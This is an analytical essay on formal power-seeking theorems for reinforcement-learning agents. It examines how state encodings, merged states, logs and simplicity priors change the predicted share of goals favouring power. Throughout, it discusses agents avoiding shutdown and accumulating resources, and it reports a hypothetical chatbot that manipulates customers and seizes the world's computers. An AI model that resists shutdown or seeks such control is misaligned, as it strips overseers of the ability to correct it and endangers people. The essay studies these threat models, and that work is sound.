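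An agent can pass through a state without ending up there. The corollary implies that a robot tends not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, but the robot may cross the centre many times. If our agent could keep its coin, it would keep it for good under one goal in eleven, and would earn and spend it under another nine. Terminal states, such as shutdown, are the exception, because an agent that enters one stays there.

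As stated, these results guarantee only that at least as many goals favour the larger side as the smaller one. The coin's nine-to-one majority comes from using the pairing argument nine times, because each goal that favours A has nine partners, one for each good that can change places with A. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a general lower bound of this kind on the share of goals that lead to power-seeking, and the bound rises with the amount of power at stake.

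Theorem 6.13 also covers only average reward, and Turner and colleagues left the link to discount rates just below 1 for future work. (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids discounting by using finite decision trees.) Randomness can also break the matching that the theorem needs. Suppose the shop sends the wrong good once in a hundred orders. Ordering B then gives a 99% chance of B and a 1% chance of C, and no relabelling turns "certainly A" into that. The theorem no longer applies, even though such a small change can hardly affect what most goals favour.

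### A hub that agents can go around

None of these results implies that agents head for hubs as such. The map with gardens shows why, since the agent there can still earn the coin but can get any of the ten goods in one step without it.

Let T be the highest reward among all ten goods, with M and c as before.

value of going straight to the best good = T

value of going through the coin = (1 − γ)c + γM

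M is never greater than T, so the coin can win only if c is greater than T. In other words, the coin's own reward has to be the highest of eleven draws, which has a probability of 1/11. As γ approaches 1, nearly all the weight falls on M, so M must also equal T. This means that the agent's favourite among the ten goods must not be A, which has a probability of 9/10. The share of goals that go through the coin is therefore

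1/11 × 9/10 = 9/110

or about 8%, down from 90%. Out of 110 goals, 90 now lead straight to a garden, 11 lead to A and 9 lead through the coin. Even those nine don't need the coin to buy anything. They favour a step with the coin because they value having it more than any of the goods, and the map doesn't let them keep it.

The table shows how the share changes with the length of the other route, for very patient agents and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin's POWER stays at 0.9 throughout.

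| Other route from the start to goods B to J | POWER of the coin | Share of goals that go through the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 90% |
| Three steps | 0.9 | 70% |
| Two steps, through a voucher | 0.9 | 45% |
| One step, through a garden | 0.9 | 8% |

With a voucher, agents that want one of the nine goods choose whichever of the two intermediate states they like better, so half of them no longer choose the coin. The three-step route gives them one less step of owning the good, and only about 22% of them like the two states along the way enough to take it. A state can therefore attract most goals without being a strict bottleneck as long as the alternatives are slower, but being a hub hardly helps if there is a shortcut.

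The gardens violate the second condition of proposition 6.9, because working and taking A are no longer the only ways to reach the goods. If we put the queue back in front of A, the rest of the proposition applies, so we can check what happens without that condition. Working still leads to more POWER than queueing, 0.9 against 0.5. But of 110 goals, queueing is now better for 11 and working for 9, which reverses the earlier majority.

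Theorem 6.13 still applies to the gardens, and it correctly implies that most agents end up with one of B to J instead of A, but it doesn't show how they get there. Losing a step doesn't change an agent's average reward, so if the agent maximises average reward, earning the coin and ignoring it are both optimal for nine goals in ten.

### When most goals avoid POWER

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample of their own in an appendix, presented here with place names added. From a crossroads, a traveller can go to an inn or a harbour. She can stay at the inn for good or take a road from there to the harbour. She can't stay at the harbour for good, but boats leave from it for two islands, and she can stay for good on either one.

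The traveller can reach all three final places from the inn, so its POWER is 3/4 for a very patient traveller with evenly spread rewards. The harbour leads only to the islands, so its POWER is 2/3. Yet by the counting rule, only a third of goals favour going to the inn, and two thirds favour going straight to the harbour. The traveller has no reason to stop at the inn on the way to an island. The stop delays the island by a step, so it helps only if a step at the inn is worth more than a step on the island, and in that case staying at the inn is better still.

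The inn's POWER includes credit for islands that the traveller can reach just as well without the inn, as the coin's does when there are gardens. Turner and colleagues say the mismatch arises because POWER averages how well agents do, whereas optimality probability depends on how often one option beats another. They recommend looking for forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the action with the larger set tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal for an agent that maximises average reward. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

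A second counterexample needs no road between the two sides. The agent can go up to a glade and stay there, or go right to an oasis, then to a rock, and from there to either the mountains or a house, where it stays. Going right leads to more POWER because the agent still has a choice to make. Suppose the discount rate is 0.12 and high rewards are more common than low ones, with the chance of a reward below x equal to x² for x between 0 and 1. The values are then:

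value of going up = glade

value of going right = 0.88 × oasis + 0.1056 × rock + 0.0144 × the better of mountains and house

Going up is now optimal for about 51% of goals, even though the oasis has slightly more POWER (0.68) than the glade (0.67). The 91% sometimes quoted for this example can't be right, because at such a low discount rate the agent is mostly comparing the rewards of the glade and the oasis. Those rewards are drawn from the same distribution, so the share must be close to half. On this map it never rises much above 51% at any discount rate, and it falls to a third as the rate approaches 1.

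Most goals favour going up because the reward distribution is skewed. The average reward is 2/3, but a single draw exceeds 2/3 in five cases out of nine. Going right gives a weighted average of several draws, which stays closer to 2/3, so going up is optimal slightly more often. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, going up is optimal for only 49.8% of goals. Turner and colleagues conclude that the map alone can't always determine which action more goals favour. If the agent could stay at the oasis, the map would meet the conditions of theorem 6.6, and more goals would favour going right at every discount rate, whatever the distribution.

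This counterexample matters less in practice than the inn because the margin is tiny and the effect disappears for patient agents. Shortcuts around a hub are common, and they remain even when agents are patient.

### From reachable outcomes to resources

The theorems compare sets of outcomes that an agent can still reach. Environment models don't treat amounts of a resource specially, so applying the theorems to money, energy or compute requires showing that an agent with more of it can reach a larger set of outcomes, and that this set contains a copy of the set it can reach with less.

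Suppose the agent can keep working after earning its first coin, up to nine coins in all, and then spends everything at once on as many different goods as it has coins. Each collection of goods is a final state with its own independent reward. There are 511 possible collections, nine with a single good and 502 with more. A very patient agent with one coin therefore keeps working under 502 out of 511 goals. With eight coins, nine goals in ten favour stopping, because the agent can then choose among nine collections, while working for a ninth coin leads only to the complete set.

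So the counting rule favours saving at first and spending later, and only one goal in 511 leads to the largest possible fortune. If we assumed instead that every extra good makes a collection better, every patient agent would save up for all nine. But the theorems were meant to hold without such an assumption about goals.

In 2019 Turner and colleagues wrote that they believed, "slightly extrapolating" from their results, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The final version of the paper presents this as a conjecture that, for discount rates near 1, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources". A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the theorems to agents that don't act optimally, but it too compares sets of outcomes.

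The conjecture's claim about other agents goes even further beyond the theorems, whose environment models have a single agent and include everyone else only as part of the rule for what follows each action. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. A proof would need a model in which the other agents have goals and options, so that one agent's gain could reduce what the others can reach.

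## Splitting one state into many, or merging many into one

The result that 9/10 of patient agents' goals favour earning the coin comes from counting final states, so it changes when the modeller lists those states differently.

### One world, five lists

Suppose good A is a bicycle that comes in nine colours, and the agent picks a colour when it takes one. The original model has a single state for owning a bicycle, while a more detailed model has one for each colour. If each state's reward is again an independent draw from one distribution, the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of eighteen final states, and only nine of them are reached through the coin. The share of goals that favour working drops from 9/10 to 1/2. If each colour also comes in nine sizes, there are 81 bicycle states, and the share is 9/90, or 1/10.

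Merging goods B to J into a single state, "bought something", also gives 1/2, as before. A model that sorts them into food, tools and toys has three final states beyond the coin, which gives 3/4. In general,

share of goals that favour working = m / (m + k)

where m is the number of final states listed beyond the coin and k is the number listed for good A.

| How the model records the goods | Final states beyond the coin | Final states for good A | Share of goals that favour working |
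|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| A in 9 colours | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| A in 9 colours and 9 sizes | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| B to J as three kinds of goods | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B to J as "bought something" | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The theorems remain true on all five lists, but they compare only two options at a time. With 81 bicycles, nine times as many goals favour working as favour taking the small red bicycle. Working also leaves the agent with more POWER than taking any particular bicycle, 0.9 against 0.5. But 90% of goals favour taking one of the bicycles. If the agent first had to take an unfinished bicycle and then choose its colour and size, the unfinished bicycle would be a hub with a POWER of 81/82, and taking it would leave the agent with more POWER than working would.

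The result also depends on who picks the colour. Suppose the agent gets one of the nine colours at random. A patient agent then compares the average of nine rewards with the best of nine. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, more than 99% of goals favour working. So the same extra detail can raise or lower the share of goals that favour working, depending on whether the agent controls it.

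### A million states that look alike

Turner answered an objection of this kind in a 2021 LessWrong post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (titled *MDPs are not subjective* on his own website). The post shows a small map on which the agent can go down to a final state, or go right, where it can reach three others. By the counting rule, 3/4 of goals favour going right. But the bottom state might be "actually a million different states which just happen to seem similar to us", in which case only about three goals in a million would favour going right. The objectors conclude, as Turner writes that he once did, that the power-seeking theorems depend on subjective modelling choices.

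His reply starts from how people train agents. A trained policy receives an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and returns an action, such as a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor. The agent's builder must encode both. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, then these encodings and the real environment together determine the states, the actions and the transition rule. Even if we don't know the encodings, we can't assume any we like.

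Turner's example is Pac-Man, in which most agents that are patient avoid the red ghost and therefore the game-over state. One could object that this state might really be a vast number of different states, such as 5 googolplex. Turner answers that this is a testable claim about the encoding, and that it is false. It would mean we could specify reward functions that distinguish between all those versions of game over. If we could, he agrees, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

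A rough count supports him. The number of different pictures that a screen of 224 by 288 dots in 16 colours can show has about 78,000 digits, whereas 5 googolplex has about a googol digits.

But the encoding still affects what the Pac-Man result means. In the version Turner and colleagues describe, the game-over screen shows the game's final configuration, so deaths in different corners are different states. Some of the thousands of outcomes still open to a player who escapes the ghost are therefore later deaths. If every game ended on the same blank screen, all deaths would be one state, and a player could avoid it only by surviving forever.

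### Choosing the encoding

One commenter on the post agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. The commenter argued that the choice of interface between agent and world is subjective, although the real world largely determines the model once designers have made that choice. As an example, the commenter imagined a version of Pac-Man with only three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. In that version each direction leads to one outcome, so going right no longer counts as seeking power.

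The commenter expected practical needs to rule out the extremes. Designers want few states, to keep the model simple, but enough for the agent to play well, which counts against both the googolplex version and the version with three. There may be no single correct encoding, but the reasonable ones would probably be similar enough to give the same answer about power-seeking.

Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what future agents will do, he would take the real environment, consider the encodings that designers might supply, fix a distribution over goals for each encoding, and see what the theory predicts. We would still be uncertain about what people will build, but he doesn't consider that subjective. He also finds it plausible, though he doesn't yet claim it, that the choice of encoding won't affect the predictions much in practice.

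The commenter also worried that testing a claim about an encoding might require running the agent to see whether it seeks power, which is exactly what one wants to avoid. Turner answered that the encodings and the behaviour of the environment are enough to test the claim without running the agent.

For an existing agent, Turner is right that the list of states is a matter of fact. But the list alone doesn't determine what share of agents work for the coin. Suppose an agent's camera can tell all 81 bicycles apart. If designers give such agents goals that have nothing to do with colour or size, 9/10 of the agents still work for the coin. If goals are spread evenly over the states, only 1/10 do. The share therefore depends mostly on the distribution over goals, which is a forecast about designers and training rather than a result about maps. This matters more when an agent's states are camera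 images. Two photographs of the same bicycle are almost never identical, so such an agent has an enormous number of states for every outcome that a person would name.

### Chords and cubes

Probability theory has an older version of this problem. According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should treat them as equally likely. But there is often more than one way to list the possibilities.

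In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and asked how likely a cube's edge is to be at most 1 centimetre. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/4, because such a cube has faces of at most 1 square centimetre out of a possible 4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8, because the cube's volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8.

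Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, relies on a form of indifference. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals partly by requiring that any assignment of values to outcomes be as likely as any rearrangement of it. This symmetry condition is weaker than treating all goals as equally likely, and it avoids one of the cube factory's problems. We don't have to decide whether rewards or their squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because squaring the rewards doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

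But the symmetry depends on the list of outcomes. If colour never matters to anyone, the distribution over goals can be symmetric over ten goods, but not over the eighteen we get by listing nine colours of bicycle separately.

The parallel with the cubes is also imperfect because length, area and volume contain the same information about a cube, while merging states removes information. Some goals can then no longer be expressed. If the model's only state for a purchase is "bought something", no reward function can describe an agent that wants good G but not good H.

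A visitor to van Fraassen's factory could also look at the machines. If they cut edges to a random length, then length is the right quantity to be indifferent about. Turner's similar advice, to look at the encoding, works for Pac-Man. To settle what share of agents would work for the coin, we would also have to look at how the agents get their goals. We can't do this yet for future agents, because the process that will give them their goals doesn't exist.

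### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but he changes the world instead of its description. He starts with a map from Turner and colleagues on which most goals favour entering either of two rooms over shutting down. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now implies that most goals favour Dreamland. In the coin example, if we replace good A with 81 dream states, 90% of patient agents choose to enter them.

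Turner's reply about encodings doesn't help here, because Dreamland really does have many states. Thorstad argues that if most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by teaching agents about it. If agents would instead notice that its states are much alike and value them similarly, we can't predict what they will do by counting states, so we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state either.

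He also gives a human example, in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those are the only outcomes, half of the rearrangements of these values favour a crime. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises this to three quarters, but does little to raise the chance that he would have turned out to be a criminal.

I think a defender of the shutdown argument can accept that agents would value the dream states alike and still count outcomes, as long as they count outcomes as separate only when the difference matters to agents' goals.

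The defender then has to show that likely goals distinguish more between the things an agent can do while running than between the ways it can be switched off. That is easy to believe for most jobs people give to machines, but it is a claim about goals, so counting states can't establish it.

### When merging does no harm

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "state abstraction" for a smaller map that stands in for a larger one. They use these abstractions mostly to make learning and planning easier, but their theory also shows which differences between states we can safely ignore.

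Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared several kinds of abstraction. The strictest of them, according to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it by two conditions, which any two states s and s′ in the same group must meet for every action a:

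reward for a at s = reward for a at s′

chance that a leads from s to group C = chance that a leads from s′ to group C, for every group C

The two states may lead to different members of a group, as long as they are equally likely to lead to the group as a whole. For example, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes grouping states by where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, regardless of the wallpaper.

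Matching rewards aren't enough to justify merging two states. Suppose an agent likes goods B and C equally, but B spoils after one step and leaves the agent with J, which it dislikes. Merging B and C would hide the reason to avoid B.

Because the definition includes rewards, a grouping can be exact for one goal and wrong for another. An agent that assigns 1 to good G and 0 to everything else needs only four states: the start, the coin, G, and "owns something else", which includes A. It can still find the best route to G with this grouping. But the counting rule now gives a share of 1/2, because there are two final states and only one of them requires the coin. The grouping therefore preserves this agent's best choice but not the number of other agents that would choose the same.

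Merging states is harmless for a whole collection of goals if each goal rewards the merged states equally, and if every action leads from them to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops a related class of abstractions whose guarantees hold relative to a distribution of tasks.

Exact merging is rarely possible in realistic environments. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate merging in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because exact merging doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an approximate rule under which states can share a group if each action has nearly the same value in all of them, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

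*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives a bound on how much reward an agent can lose in one episode by treating each group as a single state:

bound = H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P

Here H is the number of steps, η_R measures how much rewards differ within a group, and η_P measures how much the states in a group differ in where they lead. Over 100 steps, an η_R of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound, while an η_P of 0.001 adds 5. Small errors about where states lead can therefore become serious for agents that plan far ahead.

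Finding the best grouping is difficult too. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that it is NP-hard to find the abstraction that compresses the map most, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Carrying the goals across

Suppose agents care what kind of good they own, but not which one. Each agent then has one reward for all food, one for all tools and one for all toys. If we draw these three rewards and the reward for A independently, 3/4 of the agents work for the coin on both the original twelve-state map and the merged six-state map, because every goal on one map has an exact counterpart on the other.

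If we return to the original map and draw an independent reward for each of the twelve states, the share rises to 9/10. We have changed only the population, whose members now have a favourite among the foods.

The same reasoning applies to the bicycles. Agents that don't care about colour or size give all 81 bicycles the same reward, so 9/10 of these agents work, just as they did when the model had one bicycle. Adding more bicycles wouldn't change that fraction.

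The agents don't have to be completely indifferent to colour and size, either. Suppose rewards for the goods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the choice of colour and size can add at most 0.01 to the reward for a bicycle. Then at least 89% of goals favour working, however many bicycles are in the model. The result depends on how strongly goals distinguish between the states, not on how many states there are.

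We can sometimes carry goals over to the merged model even when the merged states have different rewards. A patient agent with a coin buys its favourite of the nine goods, so we can give "bought something" the highest of nine draws as its reward. The share of goals that favour working is then 9/10 again. The table's figure of 1/2 comes from giving the merged state a single draw, which ignores the agent's ability to choose among the nine goods.

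### Comparisons that survive regrouping

Some comparisons don't depend on how we list the outcomes. Under Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every outcome the other does, plus at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

If the coin could also buy any of the bicycles, working would rule out nothing, however many colours we listed. Tarsney suggests that survival is roughly like this, since an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

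This argument assumes that delay doesn't make a reward less valuable, as in Tarsney's undiscounted decision trees. A slightly impatient agent that wants a bicycle would usually take it immediately instead of earning a coin first, so the number of bicycles would matter again.

Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely if ever meet such a strict condition, because most close off something. In the original coin example, the agent gives up good A by working. To compare such options, Tarsney and Turner and colleagues allow relabelling, so that one outcome can stand in for another. But the available relabellings depend on the list of outcomes. With one bicycle, the goods beyond the coin contain a copy of what the agent gives up. With nine, each side contains a copy of the other. With 81, the bicycles still contain a copy of the goods, but the goods no longer contain a copy of the bicycles.

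## When the state records the past

Ofer Givoli, a commenter on Turner's posts, raised the objection about a million look-alike states. Givoli also objected that the agent's own actions can multiply the states. Suppose a student writes down everything they do in a blog that no one reads, and the model's states include the text of the blog. Two courses of events that differ in a single action then leave different blogs and therefore different states, so once two routes on the map separate, they never meet again.

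A map of this kind is a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions at every step, the tree is also regular, meaning all branches of the same depth have the same shape. Givoli concluded that no state on such a map has more POWER than another, although the blog does not change what the student can do.

### The coin example with a keyboard

Suppose the agent in the coin example uses a keyboard with nine keys. If the agent holds the coin, each key buys a different good. If it owns good A, the only effect of pressing a key is that the state records which one it pressed. The agent then stays in that state forever.

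Good A now leads to nine final states, from "A, pressed key 1" to "A, pressed key 9". The coin also leads to nine, so by the counting rule only 1/2 of patient agents' goals favour working. The POWER of owning A, before the agent has pressed a key, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the same as the coin's. A longer record leaves the share at 1/2. For example, if the record covers ten presses after the first choice, A and the coin each lead to about 3.5 billion final states.

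Dividing A into nine colours had the same effect, but somebody had to find nine versions of A. A log creates the versions automatically, and you can add one to any environment.

As with the colours, the share returns to 9/10 if the agents' goals ignore the record.

### Maps on which every direction is equal

Turner and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that similar states have equal POWER. They call two states similar if relabelling the map can put one in the other's place while every arrow still fits. On a symmetric map, where all the states are similar, POWER is the same everywhere. Examples are a map of four states, each with an arrow to the other three, and a ring of identical rooms, each with a door to both neighbours. Two states also have equal POWER if they lead to the same next states, so a voucher that buys the same goods as the coin has the coin's POWER.

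In a regular tree, states at the same depth are similar. But Givoli's claim that all states have equal POWER is too strong for a finite tree, because Turner and colleagues also proved that a very patient agent loses POWER whenever a step puts some final state out of reach, as every step down a tree does. With the keyboard, the start has a POWER of 18/19, the coin and good A each have 9/10, and the final states each have 1/2. This hardly affects the objection, because the agent always chooses between states one step away, which are at the same depth.

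Goals split evenly on a regular tree, although equal POWER alone doesn't guarantee this. Turner argued that if you swap everything beyond one action with everything beyond another, each goal for which the first action is better becomes a goal for which the second is better, and vice versa. This pairing leaves no goals over, so every orbit splits evenly. In the queue example, it left over goods C to J, which gave working its majority.

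So every sequence of key presses is best for the same share of goals. A population of optimal agents with evenly spread goals would behave exactly like a population that pressed keys at random. Turner compares the result to "random twitching". In the coin example, half of goals favour each option only because the start has two keys, one for each option. If eight of nine keys meant "work", 8/9 of goals would favour working.

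### A chatbot whose world is its own text

Turner first responded that including the blog is a strange modelling choice. Givoli answered that a realistic model can have the same property. If a state specifies the location of every atom, different actions will almost always lead to different states.

The argument then turned to a sales chatbot. Its state is all the text in one conversation so far, and Givoli asked whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If so, the customer can't limit what the chatbot can still write, so the map is a regular tree.

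Turner agreed but didn't consider it a problem. He thought this environment had no instrumental convergence, because most goals over texts don't favour any particular kind of message. Givoli objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might write a message that manipulates the customer, takes control of most of the world's computers and prevents anyone from interfering, to increase the payments it receives. Turner replied that Givoli had described one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and one has to show that it holds in this environment.

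Givoli then described a chatbot whose messages appear by magic in a world like ours, with a state that records every atom and is different for every sequence of messages. Turner answered that this setup has the same map as a machine that writes one string in slot 1, another in slot 2, and so on. He argued that if most goals favoured taking over the world in the first description, most would favour the corresponding strings in the second. He considered that conclusion absurd and called the argument knock-down.

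The argument shows that the map alone gives no reason to expect a takeover, but not what agents with likely goals would do. "The customer has paid" is a simple goal for someone describing the world, but a huge list of strings with no obvious pattern for someone who sees only the slots. The two descriptions share a map, but people are far more likely to give a machine the simple goal than to pick that list out of all possible ones. Turner is right about goals spread evenly over the states, and Givoli is right that companies don't choose their chatbots' goals that way.

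### Whether an irrelevant log can abolish instrumental convergence

Givoli also generalized the objection. One can add a log to any environment, however complex, without affecting anything else in it. It didn't make sense to him that a change with no practical effect could make instrumental convergence disappear.

Turner accepted that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears for most goals over the enlarged set of states. But he pointed out that goals carried over from the original states give the same reward whatever the log of past events contains, so the same share of them favours each action as before. If most of the original goals favoured avoiding shutdown, they still do.

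Both parts of this answer are correct, but they also support Givoli's main point that we should weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them. An even spread over states can't be a neutral stand-in for that weighting if an unread blog changes the result from 9/10 to 1/2.

Turner added that a log makes it much easier to write down goals that reward arbitrary behaviour. In Pac-Man, for example, it is hard to specify a reward function under which a patient player starts by circling the level counterclockwise, unless the state includes a log. Then it is enough to reward every state whose log begins with the right moves. This is true, but people who want a machine to do something useful have little reason to specify such goals.

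### When the agent can no longer act

Givoli asked what was special about a log, since a security camera in a robot's room would also record what the robot does. Turner replied that the camera stops recording choices once the robot is destroyed. From then on, the footage is the same whatever the robot would have chosen. The log that turns the map into a regular tree has to keep recording choices after the robot is destroyed.

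The coin example shows how much this matters. Here, good A stands for "switched off", and the record covers two presses after the first choice. An agent with the coin uses one press to buy a good and one to do nothing in particular, so it can reach 81 final states.

- If the log still records presses after shutdown, "switched off" also leads to 81 final states, and 1/2 of goals favour working.
- If only a running agent can add to the log, "switched off" leads to one, and 81/82 of goals favour working, or about 99%.

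So an ordinary log, which stops when the agent does, makes the majority for staying on larger than it was without a log.

Givoli answered by imagining the robot shut in a box instead of destroyed. The boxed robot can't affect anything outside, but its movements still leave the atoms inside in different arrangements, so it can reach as many states as a free robot. This works for confinement but not for shutdown, because a program that isn't running makes no choices.

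The objection therefore weakens the argument about resources more than the argument about shutdown. An agent that loses all its money can still move in as many different ways as before. If every movement leads to a different state, and goals are spread evenly over those states, a rich agent can reach no more final states than a poor one.

Turner later explored what happens when goals depend on different parts of the record. In his example, an agent looks at a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions change nothing. The table gives results for a small version with four pixels and five steps, in which each picture also shows whether the agent is alive.

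| What goals depend on | Endings if the agent dies | Endings if it survives | Share of goals that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 768 | 99.9% |
| The pictures and every key press | 256 | 768 | 75% |

A surviving agent has eight possible last pictures because five flips always change an odd number of the four pixels. The 75% in the last row is what random pressing would give, since three of the four keys avoid death on the first step. A record of what the agent saw strengthens instrumental convergence here, because a dead agent can't influence what it sees, so recording the past doesn't always weaken convergence. Adding the key presses weakens it because the record then includes actions that had no effect.

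### Physics as a log

Givoli's argument applies whenever one could infer everything the agent has done from the present state, even without an actual blog or camera. He claimed that any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets this condition, except where two actions have the same effect. If he is right, the physical world may meet it too.

The claim is too broad as stated. A Rubik's Cube is deterministic and every turn is reversible, but many sequences of turns lead to the same arrangement, so a solved cube doesn't show how somebody solved it. The state can serve as a log only if each action is reversible and each state has only one possible predecessor.

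This is more plausible if the state also includes the room, the air and the hands that turned the cube, because different sequences of turns leave slightly different traces of heat and movement. Givoli's claim is reasonable for a model that includes every atom, but it doesn't hold for reversible environments in general.

Turner later made a similar distinction, arguing that reversible physics removes instrumental convergence for most goals if the agent observes the complete state, but not necessarily if it observes only part of it. A robot that sees the cube through a camera can't detect the traces in the air. If its goals depend only on the latest image, two ways of solving the cube satisfy them equally well.

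### Giving more weight to simple goals

Givoli proposed that likely goals are mostly simple ones. A simplicity prior is a way to make this exact. It assigns each goal a weight that depends on the length of the shortest computer program that calculates its rewards:

weight of a goal ≈ 2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each additional bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight. A goal that doesn't depend on the log needs no extra bits for it. Ten two-way choices produce 1,024 possible logs, so a goal that arbitrarily counts each one as good or bad typically takes about 1,024 bits to describe, and its weight is negligible.

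Turner doubted that this would be enough, because some goals about the log are simple, such as "always press key 1". He has a point. Consider goals that each demand one exact log of n two-way choices. Such a goal takes about n bits plus some fixed number c, and there are 2^n of them, so their combined weight is

2^n × 2^−(n + c) = 2^−c

However long the log is, these goals together weigh about as much as a single goal of c bits.

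But the repair can work even if some weight remains on the log. In the keyboard example, suppose that a fraction q of the weight is on goals spread evenly over all the states, log included, and that the rest is on goals that ignore the log. Then

share of goals that favour working = 0.9 − 0.4q

If q is 10%, the share is 86%. The repair succeeds here as long as goals about the log remain a small minority.

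A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In one possible language, a program that starts with ten zeros runs normally, while any other program produces the goal "own good A". One can still write every program in this language, but more than 99.9% of the weight falls on good A. No one would choose it, but it shows that simplicity alone doesn't limit how likely a goal is. One also has to argue that short programs in some particular language resemble the goals that designers and training produce.

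Turner tried to find a guarantee that didn't require any assumption about which goals are simple. If his theorems apply to a choice, a relabelling turns each goal that favours the less powerful option into one that favours the more powerful option. Describing the new goal takes at most C more bits, so

weight of power-seeking goals ≥ 2^−C × weight of the others

Turner at first thought that C didn't depend on the environment. He later withdrew the claim, because a program that searches for the relabelling needs a description of the environment, which adds to its length. If C is 100, the guarantee is only about one part in 10^30. He expects the true weight to be much higher, because many different relabellings would work, but he hasn't proved it. On a regular tree, the same reasoning works in both directions, so it can't favour either option.

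### Where shared passages come from

If a map keeps every difference between histories, it is a tree, and only one route leads to each state. By the strict definition, every state is then a bottleneck for the states beyond it, even though separate routes never converge on any state.

Suppose the agent can earn its coin by washing dishes or by delivering letters, and the state permanently records which job it did. This gives two coin states, each leading to its own nine final states, such as "G, paid for by washing dishes". The nineteenth final state is good A, this time without a keyboard. If goals are spread evenly over these final states, 9/19 of patient agents, or 47%, go to each coin state, so neither gets a majority. But 18/19 of these agents earn a coin, which we can see only by treating the two coin states as one.

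Merging states that differ only in how an agent got a coin is harmless, like any other merging, if the difference doesn't affect the agents' goals or later options. The model has to keep stolen and earned coins apart if the police confiscate stolen ones, since the two then offer different options, or if some agents care about honesty for its own sake. Otherwise, the different ways of getting the coin all lead through the same state, because sellers accept it without asking where it came from.

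*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* shows with decision trees that the grouping can also be done at the end of the routes. Routes in these trees never rejoin, but two of them can end in the same outcome, and goals assign values only to outcomes. An agent's prospects therefore depend only on which outcomes it can still bring about, and with what probabilities. An agent that earned a coin by washing dishes has the same prospects as one that earned a coin by delivering letters, even though they are at different places in the tree. If the outcomes included the log, however, no two routes would end in the same outcome.

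### Whether this makes hubs subjective

If shared passages appear only after grouping, hubs and bottlenecks may exist only in the modeller's mind. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a rule for which goals count as meaningful. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle.

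The effect of a log also depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even the optimal policy can depend on this boundary. Suppose a robot stores all its past actions on a memory card. If the card counts as part of the environment, the state contains a complete log and the map is a tree. Different routes can lead to the same state if the card counts as part of the robot, even though the robot does the same things. Many artificial agents keep records of what they have done, which makes the unread blog example more plausible.

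For hubs, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice of frame. Abel and colleagues use it, although they also suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Whether sellers accept a stolen coin and whether an agent cares about its log are facts about the sellers and the agent. Once we have fixed the boundary, the agent's possible actions and the set of goals, the condition for grouping histories determines which ones belong together.

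Approximate equality usually has to be good enough, which brings back some choice in how to group the goods. Good B may be close enough to C to share a group, and C close enough to D, while B and D are too far apart. Several groupings are then reasonable, and they can give somewhat different shares.

One can partly test whether a grouping is right for an existing agent by offering it two ways of getting the same good. The two differ only in what the log will contain, except that one takes slightly more resources. If the agent regularly spends the extra resources to get a particular log, its goals depend on the log, and a model that ignores the log will mispredict its behavior.

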